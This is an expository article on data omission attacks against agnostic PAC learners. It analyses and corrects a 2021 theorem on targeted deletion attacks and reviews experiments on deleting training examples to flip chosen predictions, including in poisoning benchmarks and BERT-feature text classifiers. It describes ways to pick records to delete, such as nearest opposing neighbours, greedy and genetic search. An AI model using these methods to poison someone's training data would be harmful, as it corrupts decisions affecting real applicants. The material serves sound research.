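# Data omission attacks on agnostic PAC learners

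## What an agnostic learner promises and what a deleting adversary may do

In a data omission attack, someone deletes part of a machine-learning system's training data but neither adds nor alters any examples, so every remaining record is genuine. These attacks matter to computational learning theory, the mathematical study of how well algorithms can generalise from a limited number of examples, because some of its guarantees sound broad enough to cover them. An algorithm with one such guarantee, called agnostic PAC ("probably approximately correct"), does nearly as well as the best rule in a fixed class when given enough examples, whatever the data look like. Whether an attacker can defeat such an algorithm by deleting examples depends on what counts as defeat, what fraction of the examples is deleted and how rich the class of rules is.

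Take a bank that decides on loans. It has m past loans on file, each with a description x of the borrower (income, say, and existing debt) and a label y, repaid or defaulted. A learner is an algorithm that turns such a file into a rule h, which approves or refuses every later applicant. The theory models the bank's customers as a probability distribution D over pairs (x, y) and assumes that the m records are independent draws from D. The error of a rule is the probability that it misjudges a fresh pair from D:

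L_D(h) = P[h(x) ≠ y]

The bank cannot compute this because it does not know D, but it can compute the training error, the share of the records on file that the rule gets wrong.

Two applicants with the same income and debt may have different outcomes, so even a perfect analyst will make some mistakes. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) note in their textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* that, without assumptions about the true distribution D, no algorithm can guarantee a rule close to the best of all conceivable rules. The theory therefore compares the learner with the best rule in a hypothesis class H, a set of prediction rules chosen in advance. OPT is the error of that best rule on D, and the learner is judged by its excess error, which is its own error minus OPT.

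### The guarantee and the order of its terms

Leslie Valiant gave the original definition in *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984). He called a class of programs learnable if a single algorithm, for every program in the class and every distribution over the examples, runs in polynomial time and, with high probability, outputs a program that is almost always right. Valiant's learner received randomly drawn positive examples and, in some versions, could also query an oracle. He used one parameter for both the chance of failure and the size of the error, but noted that two would be more precise, and later authors use δ and ε. His setting is now called the realizable case, in which some rule in H makes no errors, so OPT is zero.

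Few banks are in that position. The agnostic version, whose formalization Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David credit to David Haussler's work of 1992, drops the assumption. In Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's wording of it, H is agnostic PAC learnable if there exist a learner and a function m_H(ε, δ) with the following property. For every ε and δ between 0 and 1, and for every distribution D, the learner, run on at least m_H(ε, δ) independent examples from D, returns with probability at least 1 − δ a rule h that satisfies

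L_D(h) ≤ OPT + ε

The learner's success is now measured against the best rule in H. If that rule misjudges 20% of applicants, a learner with ε = 0.01 may misjudge 21% and still succeed. When OPT is zero, the agnostic guarantee reduces to the realizable one.

The definition fixes the learner and the required file size first, then D, then the draw of the records. The bank must therefore choose an algorithm and a file size before it knows anything about its customers, and the bound must hold for every D. For any D, there may still be files from which the learner returns something useless, such as one that by chance contains the same kind of borrower over and over. The definition allows these files because their total probability is at most δ when the records are drawn from D. That limit does not apply to files an attacker has edited, so an attacker may produce a bad file with probability greater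 than δ.

### Richness of the class and the price of sampling

The number of examples the learner needs depends on H through one number, the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d. This is the largest number of points that the rules in H can label in every possible way. Suppose the bank looks only at income, and every rule in H has the form "approve from income t upwards". A single applicant can be approved or refused, depending on t. Two applicants with different incomes cannot be labelled in all four ways, because no threshold approves the poorer and refuses the richer. So thresholds have d = 1.

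Suppose the bank now plots income against debt, draws a straight line and approves everyone on one side of it. These rules are half-planes. They can label any three points that are not on a single line in all eight possible ways. No set of four points can receive all sixteen labellings. For example, if the points are the corners of a square, no line separates one diagonal pair from the other. Half-planes therefore have d = 3. If H contains every possible labelling of the plane, d is infinite and no learner has a PAC guarantee for H.

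The most natural learner is empirical risk minimization, which outputs the rule in H that makes the fewest errors on the examples received. It is not obvious that this should work. For one rule fixed in advance, the training error behaves like an opinion poll and lies within about 1/√m of the true error. The learner, however, picks its rule after looking at the data, and in a rich class some bad rule may look good by luck. What saves the method is uniform convergence: with high probability, the training errors of *all* rules in H are close to their true errors at once. Suppose they are all within ε/2. Write ĥ for the rule with the lowest training error, h* for the best rule in H, and L_S for the training error. Then

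L_D(ĥ) ≤ L_S(ĥ) + ε/2 ≤ L_S(h*) + ε/2 ≤ L_D(h*) + ε = OPT + ε

The middle step holds because ĥ has the lowest training error, and the outer steps use closeness for ĥ and h*. *Fast Agnostic Learners in the Plane* (2025) states the standard result that of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² independent examples suffice for both uniform convergence and agnostic learning. Equivalently, m examples give an excess error of order √((d + ln(1/δ))/m), or √(d/m) for short. For half-planes and 10,000 records, this is about 1.7 percentage points, ignoring constants.

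According to *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026), the early bounds carried an extra logarithmic factor until Michel Talagrand's 1994 work removed it and showed that empirical risk minimization is optimal in the agnostic setting. This optimality is for the worst case over all D. *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2024) treats OPT as a parameter and finds that empirical risk minimization then misses the best possible error by a factor of √ln(1/OPT), as does every other learner that must output a rule from H. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (2026) gives a learner that is optimal, up to constants, at every fixed OPT. These results all assume clean data. In the study of attacks, √(d/m) is mainly a yardstick, because an increase in average error well below it is hard to distinguish from the effect of an unlucky sample.

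### Why deletion voids the premise

The bank chooses an income threshold for approving loans. Of its 10,000 records, 1,000 show an income of exactly 30,000, and of those borrowers 600 defaulted and 400 repaid. Everyone with a lower income defaulted, and everyone with a higher income repaid. For simplicity, we assume that these proportions also hold in the true distribution. The best threshold refuses applicants at 30,000 and has an error of 4%. The threshold that accepts them has an error of 6%.

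An attacker deletes 201 of the defaults at an income of 30,000, leaving 399 defaults and 400 repayments. Accepting these applicants now produces 399 training errors and rejecting them produces 400, so empirical risk minimization accepts them. The resulting rule has an error of about 4.1% on the remaining 9,799 records but a true error of 6%, so uniform convergence has failed for the very rule that the learner picked. Without deletions, a random sample of 10,000 records would contain more repayments than defaults at that income less than once in a billion times.

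An agnostic guarantee covers every distribution, but it requires a sample drawn independently from that distribution. The surviving records are not an independent sample from D or any other distribution, because whether a given default stayed in the file depended on how many others the attacker had counted. The guarantee therefore does not apply to this file.

The reply works better against an adversary that must choose what to remove before the sample is drawn. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024; Gregory Valiant, not Leslie) defines this weaker kind of removal. The adversary picks an event E that has probability 1 − η under D, and the learner receives independent draws from D conditioned on E. For example, a bank branch might never file the defaults from one postcode. The agnostic guarantee still applies, but to the wrong population,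 because the learner comes close to the best rule for customers as they appear in the incomplete file, and the bank also lends to customers like those missing from it.

### The choices that define an attack

The attacker who counted the records is a sample-aware adversary, and the one who must commit beforehand is an oblivious adversary. Seeing the records gives the attacker a bounded advantage. Blanc and Valiant prove that if a learner works against an oblivious adversary on m examples, it also works against the sample-aware one, at the same η, when it runs on m records picked at random from a much larger file. The attacker sees the large file but cannot know which records will be picked. For removal, a file of order m⁴ is enough at any fixed tolerance, however many kinds of record there are. The result is more theoretical than practical, because a learner that needs 1,000 examples would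 require roughly a trillion records. The theorem also applies only to the learner with the random selection added, not to the original learner.

Some increase in sample size is unavoidable in general. Blanc and Valiant give the example of estimating how many different items a source emits when it draws uniformly from an unknown subset of N possible items. About √N samples suffice against oblivious removal, up to logarithmic factors, but the task takes about N against sample-aware removal. In a sample of size √N, the evidence is the few items that occur twice, and an attacker who can see those repeats can delete them. This is not a classification task, so the example does not establish a gap of that size for agnostic learners.

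An attack also has a budget k, the largest number of examples the adversary may delete. The corresponding fraction is η = k/m. In the loan example, k is 201 and η is about 2%. A clerk who can shred 50 folders has a fixed k, so the bank can reduce the damage by collecting more records, which shrinks η. But if a data supplier controls one record in fifty, η is fixed, and collecting more data reduces the sampling error without reducing the attacker's share.

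Much of the theory concerns adversaries who may do more than delete. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, let the adversary replace up to a fraction η of the examples with arbitrary ones, and other models allow additions. A learner that withstands k replacements can also be used against k deletions, by filling the gaps with dummy records and shuffling the file before running it. An attack by replacement may not work with deletion alone, because it may rely on forged records. The difference is clearest in the realizable case, where some rule in H fits all the original records. That rule also fits all the remaining records, whichever ones the attacker removed, so deletion cannot produce evidence against it and can only remove evidence against other rules.

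### Two meanings of defeat

Finally, attacks differ in their aim. In an untargeted attack, the adversary tries to raise the learner's average error, as a competitor might if it wanted a bank to make bad lending decisions in general. In a targeted attack, the adversary knows the test case and wants the learner to decide that one case wrongly. Hanneke and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant who tampers with the bank's training set to get his own application approved.

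Write A for the learner, S for the original file and S′ for any file that results from deleting at most k records of S. The two aims lead to two different quantities:

- Untargeted: the maximum over S′ of P[A(S′)(x) ≠ y]
- Targeted: P[some S′ exists for which A(S′)(x) ≠ y]

Both figures are probabilities over a fresh case (x, y) from D, averaged over the draw of S. The untargeted adversary must choose a single set of deletions for all applicants, while the targeted adversary may choose a new set for each one, so the targeted figure is always at least as large as the untargeted one. The targeted figure is the deletion version of what Hanneke and colleagues call adversarial risk.

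Deletions can change the decision for one applicant while barely changing the average error. If only 10 of the 10,000 records in the loan example showed an income of 30,000, with 6 defaults and 4 repayments, deleting 3 of the defaults would move the threshold, and the bank would lend to an applicant at that income who is going to default. The bank's average error would rise by 0.02 percentage points. The sampling error for thresholds on a file of this size is about one point, so nobody monitoring the average would notice the change.

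Some applicants get a wrong decision even without an attack, so Hanneke and colleagues separate ordinary error from the attacker's contribution. They call the latter prediction instability, which is the probability that some permitted change to the file alters the learner's decision on a random case, whether the new decision is right or wrong. Adversarial risk is at least the larger of ordinary error and instability, and at most their sum. These bounds require only that decisions are binary and that the attacker may leave the file unchanged, so they also hold for deletions. Stability alone is easy to achieve, since a bank that refuses everyone will do so whatever an attacker does to its records.

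The agnostic PAC guarantee bounds only the average error. Even with no records deleted, it does not guarantee a correct prediction for any particular applicant. A targeted attack can therefore succeed while the learner's excess error stays below ε, as the guarantee requires.

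## The 2021 theorem on omission attacks

*Broadly Applicable Targeted Data Sample Omission Attacks* (Barash, Farchi, Kraus and colleagues, 2021) describes an attacker who picks one test case, leaves it untouched and removes training examples until the learner misclassifies it. Most of the paper reports experiments, but it also contains a theorem. According to the abstract, the theorem shows that the attack succeeds "with high probability against any successful simplified agnostic PAC learner", subject to conditions on the dataset size and the distribution. An earlier workshop paper by the same group, *Learner Independent Targeted Data Omission Attacks*, had claimed success regardless of the target learner based only on experiments.

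Theorem 1's conclusions concern the neighbourhood of the test case and the average error. A learner can satisfy both and still decide the test case correctly. A stronger theorem that ruled this out would settle the question for targeted attacks, because it would show that no agnostic guarantee protects a chosen test case.

### Labels fixed by a function

In the simplified setting, each description x has one true label f(x), where the function f need not lie in H. The error L_P(h) of a rule h is the probability that h(x) ≠ f(x) when x is drawn from a distribution P over descriptions.

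The earlier loan file does not fit this setting, because borrowers with the same income had different outcomes. A bank that recorded several hundred facts about each borrower would come closer. In *The sample complexity of agnostic learning under deterministic labels*, Ben-David and Urner (2014) study this setting because it is reasonable to assume that a huge number of features almost fully determines the label. The problem is still agnostic because the true pattern may be too complex for any rule in H to match. If H contains only half-planes and the boundary between repayers and defaulters is jagged, OPT is positive even though each borrower's features fully determine the outcome.

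This setting is usually called agnostic learning with deterministic labels. Ben-David and Urner found that, unlike in ordinary agnostic learning, the VC dimension d does not determine the number of examples a learner needs. For every d, some classes require on the order of d/ε² examples, while others need only about d/ε. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* relates the difference to the diameter of H, the largest number of points on which two of its rules disagree. When the diameter is infinite, a learner needs at least on the order of 1/ε² examples. Two half-planes usually disagree on infinitely many points, so √(d/m) remains a reasonable benchmark for half-planes. When the diameter is a finite number K, about K^(1/3)/ε examples are enough for a fixed d, up to logarithmic factors. The learner that achieves this combines empirical risk minimization with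 memorization. It returns the recorded label for any x in its file and uses the fitted rule for every other x.

### The ball around the target

Suppose a rival lender wants the bank to turn away one applicant, x_t, who would repay. The theorem concerns a ball B around x_t, meaning all descriptions within some fixed distance of hers. Some people in the ball would repay, and others would default. The rival wants the bank to give x_t the defaulters' label, which is called the "wrong" label in the theorem because it is wrong for her, although it is correct for them. Let γ be the mass of the defaulters in the ball, meaning their total probability under P.

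The theorem assumes that the file is large enough for the learner's guarantee to hold at the given ε and δ. It also assumes that the distribution has a ball around x_t with

γ > ε + OPT

The attack then turns P into an altered distribution P′. Outside the ball, P′ is the same as P. Inside it, a mass γ′ moves from the repayers to the defaulters. For a learner trained on examples from P′, the theorem draws two conclusions, which hold with probability at least 1 − δ:

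- Ball bound: the defaulters in B whom the learned rule approves have mass at most ε + OPT. Since γ is larger than that, the rule must refuse part of the ball.
- Accuracy bound: the error of the learned rule on the original distribution P is at most ε + OPT + γ′.

Read together, they describe an attack that takes effect near the target and that hardly shows in the learner's accuracy.

The proof uses the fact that an agnostic guarantee holds for every distribution, including P′. The learned rule therefore has an error of at most ε + OPT on P′. Every approved defaulter counts toward that error, which gives the ball bound. P and P′ differ only in where they put a mass of γ′, so a rule's errors on the two distributions differ by at most γ′, which gives the accuracy bound.

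### An optimum under the wrong distribution

The proof is wrong to use the bound ε + OPT. The guarantee compares the learner with the best rule on the distribution that supplied the examples. For examples from P′, the bound is therefore ε + OPT′, where OPT′ is the lowest error that any rule in H has on P′. OPT, the lowest error on P, can be smaller than OPT′ because the attack may move probability mass onto customers whom the best rule for P misclassifies.

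For example, suppose that repayers in the ball make up 11.5% of all customers and defaulters in the ball 9%, and that H contains two rules. The careful rule misclassifies only some of the defaulters in the ball, who make up 2% of all customers, so OPT is 2%. The blunt rule refuses everybody in the ball and makes no errors outside it, so its error is 11.5%. The attack moves a mass of 5% from the repayers in the ball to the defaulters whom the careful rule misclassifies. On P′, the careful rule has an error of 7% and the blunt rule 6.5%. Given enough examples from P′, empirical risk minimization picks the blunt rule, whose true error is 11.5%. The theorem's accuracy bound is only 7% plus ε, so it is false as stated.

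The bounds can be repaired by replacing OPT with OPT + γ′, because moving a mass γ′ raises the error of any rule by at most γ′, and so OPT′ ≤ OPT + γ′. The ball bound then becomes ε + OPT + γ′, and the accuracy bound becomes ε + OPT + 2γ′. In the example, the repaired accuracy bound is 12% plus ε. The blunt rule's 11.5% is close to that, and other figures would bring it closer, so the factor of two cannot be removed. The paper cites an Appendix A that might close the gap, but its version of 5 May 2021 ends at the list of references and has no appendix.

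### From moved mass to deleted records

A more basic problem is that an attacker who deletes records does not move mass. To make repayers rarer and defaulters more common while everything else keeps its share, an attacker has to replace a repayer's record with a defaulter's, and replacement is the stronger attack that allows forged records.

*On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (2025) gives a definition of deletion at the level of distributions that makes the difference measurable. An adversary that deletes a fraction η can turn P into P′ only if some distribution R of deleted examples satisfies

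P = (1 − η)P′ + ηR

The survivors and the deleted examples must together make up the original population, so deletion can multiply a group's share by at most 1/(1 − η). The attack in the example raised the defaulters in the ball from 9% to 14% of the population. To do this by deletion alone, an attacker would have to delete at least 36% of the records, leaving at most 9/14 of the file. Deleting 5% of the records can raise the defaulters' share only to about 9.5%. If the attacker deletes repayers who make up 5% of customers, the careful rule has an error of 2.1% on the remaining records and the blunt rule has an error of 6.8%. Empirical risk minimization therefore keeps the careful rule, and the attack fails.

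What deletion does produce is P conditioned on the region that survives. Suppose the attacker removes a region A of mass γ′, here all the repayers in the ball, and let P′ now stand for the distribution of everyone else. For any rule h, the customers outside A whom h misjudges have mass (1 − γ′)L_P′(h) under P, and this is at most L_P(h). For the best rule in H, that gives (1 − γ′)OPT′ ≤ OPT. The learned rule ĥ has an error of at most OPT′ + ε on P′, so the customers outside A whom it misjudges have mass

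(1 − γ′)L_P′(ĥ) ≤ (1 − γ′)(OPT′ + ε) ≤ OPT + ε

The defaulters in the ball all lie outside A, so this is the original ball bound. Even if ĥ misclassifies everyone inside A as well, its total error is at most ε + OPT + γ′, which is the original accuracy bound. Both of the theorem's bounds therefore hold for real deletion, although the paper's proof is for a different operation.

The remaining step goes from the distribution to the bank's actual file. Barash and colleagues treat the reduced file as if it came from P′. This is exactly right for oblivious removal as Blanc and Valiant define it, in which the attacker fixes the region A in advance and cannot react to the file. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (2020) relies on the same fact when it applies uniform convergence to the records that survive such an attack. Barash and colleagues' proof does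 not cover a sample-aware attacker.

A region of mass γ′ contains about γ′m of the m records, so the budget k must also be about that large, with some allowance for random variation in that number. The file must be large enough that at least m_H(ε, δ) records remain after the deletion, or the learner has no guarantee at the stated ε and δ.

### What the ball bound says about the target

The ball bound limits the mass of defaulters whom the bank would approve, but the same limit holds when no records have been deleted from the file. A learner trained on examples from P has an error of at most ε + OPT, and approved defaulters are part of that error. This is the argument in the theorem's proof with P in place of P′. In the version with moved mass, the repaired bound after the attack is ε + OPT + γ′, which is even weaker than the bound of ε + OPT without an attack.

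The ball bound also does not constrain the decision on x_t, because she is a single point, and a single point has mass zero in a continuous population. The bank could refuse every defaulter around her and still approve her without violating the bound. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) points to the underlying reason, which is that PAC learning assumes the test example is independent of the training data. This assumption fails once an adversary changes the data with the test case in mind.

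The conclusion can extend to the target under an extra geometric assumption. Suppose that H consists of half-planes and that the defaulters surround x_t so evenly that every half-plane containing her also contains at least half of their mass. Any half-plane that approves her then also approves defaulters of mass at least γ/2. If γ/2 is greater than ε + OPT, this contradicts the ball bound, so a learner that outputs half-planes must refuse her, except with probability δ. But the ball bound also held before the deletion, so the bank would have refused her anyway. For any other class too, if the ball bound forces a wrong decision on a target after the deletion, it already forced that decision before.

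Once the records of the repayers in the ball are deleted, P′ gives those repayers no mass, and the guarantee on P′ does not restrict what the learner decides about them or about x_t. Whether the learner refuses her depends on how it extends its decisions to places where it has no data. For a nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest record on file, the attack provably works. If the attacker removes every repayer in the ball and a single defaulter remains there, the record closest to x_t is a default, and the rule refuses her. This argument does not need γ to exceed ε + OPT, but it relies on how the rule operates. A theorem about all agnostic learners can use only their guarantee.

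### Learners that no deletion can move

The claim that the attack works against any successful learner also fails for a simple class. Let H contain only the rule f, so that OPT is zero. A learner that ignores its file and always outputs f satisfies the agnostic guarantee for every ε and δ, even with no examples. The distribution may well have a ball around x_t with γ > ε, and the theorem then applies. Both of its bounds hold, because the bank approves no defaulters and has zero error, but the bank also approves x_t, whichever records the attacker deletes.

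A valid theorem about every learner therefore needs a condition on how rich H is. General lower bounds in learning theory have similar conditions. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, the lower bound on the number of examples applies only to non-degenerate classes, which must contain two rules that agree at one point and disagree at certain others. This condition excludes classes with a single rule.

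When f is in H, an attack on empirical risk minimization needs H to contain a rule that is wrong about x_t and that at most k records contradict. Suppose H consists of f and a rule g that misclassifies x_t along with 20% of all customers. In a file of 400 records, about 80 contradict g. If an attacker deletes 20 of them, 60 remain, while f still makes no training errors, so the learner outputs f. Half-planes can include a suitable rule if few customers lie between x_t and the true boundary, but not if x_t is an applicant far on the safe side with many similar repayers between her and the boundary.

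Even with a rich class, the claim fails if the target is a fixed person. Any agnostic learner for half-planes can be modified to approve applicant x_t whatever the file contains, so that no deletion can make the bank refuse her. If x_t has mass zero, this change does not affect the average error, and the guarantee still holds. The modified learner's rules are no longer exactly half-planes, but the agnostic guarantee does not require the output to lie in H. The rival could choose another applicant, but for each applicant named in advance who would repay, some learner with the full guarantee is immune. The adversarial risk of Hanneke and colleagues avoids this problem because it averages over randomly drawn test cases, and bounds that hold for every learner must take a similar form.

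### Four hundred records and twenty deletions

Barash and colleagues keep the budget at k ≤ √m. For a file of 400 records, this allows 20 deletions, so η is 5%, and the attacker can clear repayers with a mass γ′ of at most about 5% from the ball. But if γ′ is exactly 5%, a file contains 20 of these repayers on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.4, and more than four files in ten contain too many to delete. For a 95% chance that 20 deletions are enough, γ′ has to be about 3.6% or less.

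The condition on the defaulters requires a larger group. Half-planes have d = 3, so 400 records give an ε of about √(3/400), or 8.7%, ignoring constants. Even if OPT is zero, the defaulters in the ball must exceed this share, which is about 35 records. If the best half-plane misjudges 5% of customers, they must exceed about 55 records. The attacker has to delete no more than 20 repayers. The theorem's conditions therefore describe an applicant whose neighbourhood has at least seven defaulters for every four repayers before any deletion.

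With a budget of √m, the attacker can clear a mass of about 1/√m, while the condition requires defaulters of mass at least √(d/m), which is √d times as much however large m is. For richer classes, the condition is impossible to meet at realistic sample sizes. Linear rules on images of 28 by 28 pixels, the format of the MNIST handwritten digits that Barash and colleagues use in their experiments, have d = 785. With 400 examples, the required mass is at least √(785/400), or about 1.4, but no ball has a mass greater than 1. A learner may do much better than √(d/m) on a favourable distribution, but the theorem covers every learner with the guarantee, so ε has to be the guaranteed value.

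The repayers in the ball make up at most 5% of customers, and the guarantee allows the learner's error to exceed OPT by 8.7 percentage points. If the best half-plane approves all of these repayers, a learner could refuse them all, copy the half-plane everywhere else and still meet the guarantee without any attack. The harm from an attack with a budget of √m is therefore within the excess error that the guarantee already allows for half-planes.

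For classes with a finite diameter, however, ε can shrink roughly as 1/m, while the mass the attacker can clear shrinks only as 1/√m. If the file is large enough and OPT is small, the condition can hold even where defaulters are a small minority of the ball.

### A ceiling on the average error

The accuracy bound is the theorem's main substantive result, and it favours the defender. If an attacker deletes every record in a region of mass γ′ chosen in advance, the average error of any agnostic PAC learner stays below ε + OPT + γ′, except with probability δ, as long as enough records survive. The derivation for real deletion does not use the ball. It does not need deterministic labels either, because A can be any set of pairs (x, y), such as all defaults from one postcode. The bound therefore holds in the full agnostic setting.

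For the bank with 400 records and an attacker with 20 deletions, the ceiling rises by about 5 percentage points. That is less than the 8.7 points of sampling error the bank already had to accept, so its average error alone would not reliably reveal the attack. If customer x_t is in the cleared region, the bank could refuse her without exceeding the bound, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will.

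## Experiments that delete training examples

Barash and colleagues tested their attack on ordinary learners, retraining each one after the deletions to see whether its decision on the chosen test case had changed. If the decision changes, that learner is fragile at that point, but no number of such results proves that every learner is fragile. For example, a learner that approves applicant x_t whatever its training file contains would make the same decision after any deletions.

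### Choosing what to delete

An attacker who may delete 20 of 400 records has more than 10³³ sets to choose from, which is too many to try. Barash and colleagues used three shortcuts. The simplest deletes the target's nearest opposing neighbours, which are the most similar examples whose label contradicts the one the attacker wants. For applicant x_t, these are the repayers most like her. This method needs a measure of similarity but no access to the learner, and it is the closest of the three to the theorem's method of clearing a ball.

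Greedy search builds the set one deletion at a time, always taking the example whose removal pushes the decision furthest in the desired direction. If it retrains the learner for every candidate, it needs 7,810 training runs to pick 20 records out of 400. It can also miss good sets. If two records are near-duplicates, deleting either one changes almost nothing, so greedy search may never delete both. Genetic search keeps a pool of complete sets, tests each one, drops the weakest, and recombines and randomly alters the rest.

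The cap of √m deletions is 5% of a dataset with 400 examples, 2% of one with 2,500, and 0.4% of one with 60,000. A success rate on a small dataset is therefore weak evidence of how well the same rule would work on a large one.

### Attacks on a known learner

The experiments used 400 synthetic points, 400 MNIST digits (of which the attacker removed 20), IMDB film reviews, and 250 small colour photographs from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The learners included neural networks, support vector machines and decision trees. In white-box attacks, where the attacker knows the learner, the success rate ranged from 58% to 100%, and was 80% on the film reviews. The abstract describes the results more favourably, as "above 80%, and in some cases 100%".

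Rates this high are strong evidence that common learners can be fragile, but weaker evidence about agnostic PAC learners, because practical learners often lack the agnostic PAC guarantee. For example, a support vector machine minimises a smoother penalty instead of the number of training errors, and on some distributions its error stays well above OPT no matter how many examples it receives.

Barash and colleagues also report that the attacks barely changed the models' accuracy. This is expected from the ceiling on the average error when an attacker deletes a few per cent of the training examples. A real loss of half a percentage point could also easily go unnoticed, because at 90% accuracy a test set of 1,000 cases gives a standard error of about one point.

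Interpreting the success rates also requires knowing how often deleting the same number of examples at random would change the decision. Retraining a neural network from a new random starting point can change a borderline decision even when no examples are deleted. If random deletion flipped 10% of the targets, a 100% success rate would still be impressive, but chance would account for most of a 15% rate.

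### The comparison with a poisoning benchmark

That caution matters most for the black-box attacks, in which the attacker does not know the victim's learner. On CIFAR-10, these attacks succeeded against three networks in 15%, 14% and 25% of cases. Barash and colleagues compare the first two results with a benchmark average of 8.5%.

The benchmark comes from *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020), which tests attacks on image classifiers under uniform conditions. The victim takes a network already trained on other images, freezes all but its last layer, and trains that layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images. The attacker may alter 25 of them, changing each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255. The 8.5% figure matches the black-box result for Bullseye Polytope, the strongest tested attack that leaves the test image untouched.

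The omission attack's higher score does not show that deletion is the more powerful operation. For 2,500 images, the cap of √m allows 50 deletions, twice the 25 alterations allowed in the benchmark. Neither operation includes the other, since the benchmark's attacker can plant misleading images by adjusting pixels slightly but cannot remove any, while the omission attacker can only remove them. Replacement is stronger than deletion in theory, but only because it allows arbitrary forged records, which the benchmark forbids.

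The benchmark also defines success more strictly, since the network must assign the target to one specified wrong class. With ten classes, an attack has nine ways to succeed if any wrong class counts. Sampling error also makes the difference uncertain. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran 100 trials per test. If Barash and colleagues did the same for each network, the comparison would be 29 successes against 17, in 200 trials each, a gap of slightly under two standard errors.

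Even within the benchmark, an attack's success depends heavily on the victim. Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 85% of trials when the attacker knew the network and in 8.5% when the attacker did not. On the benchmark's website, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues also give results for networks trained from scratch. Witches' Brew, the strongest attack in that setting, succeeded in 45% of trials against ResNet-18, 25% against MobileNetV2 and 8% against VGG11. The attacker had access to ResNet-18, which may explain part of the difference.

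Attack success also depends on how the victim trains. Feature Collision, an older attack, succeeded in 92% of trials when Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced its original conditions, but in only 51% once the victim randomly flipped and cropped the training images, as is standard practice. Success also varied greatly with the pair of classes involved, so they drew targets at random. These attacks alter images, so the numbers do not carry over to deletion, but the same precautions apply because a success rate on hand-picked targets does not estimate the probability that a random test case is vulnerable.

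*Learner Independent Targeted Data Omission Attacks* introduced the omission attack in 2020, motivated by the fact that poisoning attacks optimised for one learner often fail against others. The paper named the omission attack's generality as a major advantage, but later results support that argument only partly. The black-box rates of 14% to 25% are far below 58%, the lowest white-box rate, so the omission attack also seems to be much less effective against an unknown learner.

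### Deletion against nearest neighbours

A short calculation finds the best deletions against the K-nearest-neighbours rule, which gives a test case the most common label among the K training examples most similar to it. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, used this to compare deletion with other attacks. They trained the rule on all 60,000 MNIST training digits and calculated how many changes to the training set it would take to make the rule misclassify each of 10,000 test digits.

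Suppose a bank uses this rule with K = 5, and the five borrowers most like an applicant all repaid. To reverse the prediction, an attacker who can replace records needs to turn three of the five neighbours into defaulters. An attacker who can add records also needs three, because three forged defaulters identical to the applicant displace the three most distant neighbours. But when an attacker deletes a neighbour, the next most similar borrower takes its place, and that borrower probably repaid too.

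With two labels and an odd K, the exact number of deletions needed can be calculated. The rule changes its decision once (K + 1)/2 of the K nearest records carry the wrong label. With K = 5, the attacker must therefore bring the third-nearest defaulter into the top five, so at most two repayers can remain ahead of that defaulter. If 40 repayers are more similar to the applicant than that defaulter is, the attacker must delete 38 of them. An attacker who could replace records would need only three changes.

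Gao and colleagues found the same pattern on MNIST, where deletion was by far the weakest of the three attacks. The number of examples an attacker needed to replace or add grew almost in proportion to K, while accuracy on clean data fell slightly. With a large K, the rule still classified around 80% of the test digits correctly when the attacker could replace 100 training examples for each test digit.

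Gao and colleagues did not test deletion on their other learners, logistic regression and several neural networks. No efficient method is known for finding the best attack on these learners, so they used a simple one that adds copies of the test image with the wrong label. The networks with the highest accuracy on clean data tended to lose more accuracy under this attack. Gao and colleagues suggest that models that closely fit, or even memorise, their training data are easier to mislead about a specific case. Dropout and L2 regularisation, two common remedies for overfitting, raised a small network's accuracy on clean data but lowered its accuracy under attack.

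This finding probably does not extend to deletion. A model that memorises its data will also memorise a forged copy of the test case, but a deletion attack adds no such copy. In the extreme case, the nearest-neighbour rule with K = 1 fits its training data perfectly, and a single forged copy of the test case with the wrong label can overturn its decision. To do the same by deletion, an attacker must remove every example with the correct label that is closer to the test case than the nearest example with the wrong label, and in a dense region there may be hundreds of these.

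### Counting the deletions behind one prediction

Deletion is also useful to people who are not attackers. A student given a poor grade by an automated marking system might ask which training essays were responsible. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, looked for the smallest set of training examples whose removal would flip a given prediction. They suggest that people could contest a decision by arguing that the examples in this set are mislabelled or irrelevant. An attacker able to delete that many examples could remove the same set to flip the prediction.

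Their learner was logistic regression, which outputs a probability f(x) that a text belongs to one of two classes and compares it with a threshold, usually one half. Retraining the model for every possible set is impossible, so they used influence functions, which estimate the effect of a deletion without retraining. Deleting example i from a file of m examples changes the predicted probability for the test case x_t by approximately

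(1/m) ∇f(x_t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z_i)

Here ∇L(z_i) is the gradient of the training loss on example i, the direction in which this example alone would change the model's parameters most. The matrix H holds the second derivatives of the average training loss, including the regularisation term, and measures how strongly the whole file resists a parameter change in each direction. The gradient ∇f(x_t) converts the resulting parameter change into a change in the prediction.

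The basic search ranks the examples by this estimate and adds up their estimated effects until the total crosses the threshold. The estimate becomes less accurate as the set of removed examples grows, so Yang and colleagues added a refinement that updates the parameters as if the whole set had been removed, recalculates the influence of each example in it, and looks for a smaller set within it. The refinement took 2.3 passes on average. The team then deleted the examples, retrained the model and checked whether the prediction had changed.

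The experiments used two representations of each text, one based on the words it contains and the other on features from BERT, an early language model. The table gives the average size k of the sets the refined search returned, and the share of all test cases whose prediction flipped after retraining. The √m column shows how many deletions Barash and colleagues' cap would allow.

| Texts | m | √m | Average k, words | Average k, BERT | Flipped, words | Flipped, BERT |
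|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 6,920 | 83 | 151 | 303 | 78% | 72% |
| Graded essays | 11,678 | 108 | 134 | 135 | 11% | 8% |
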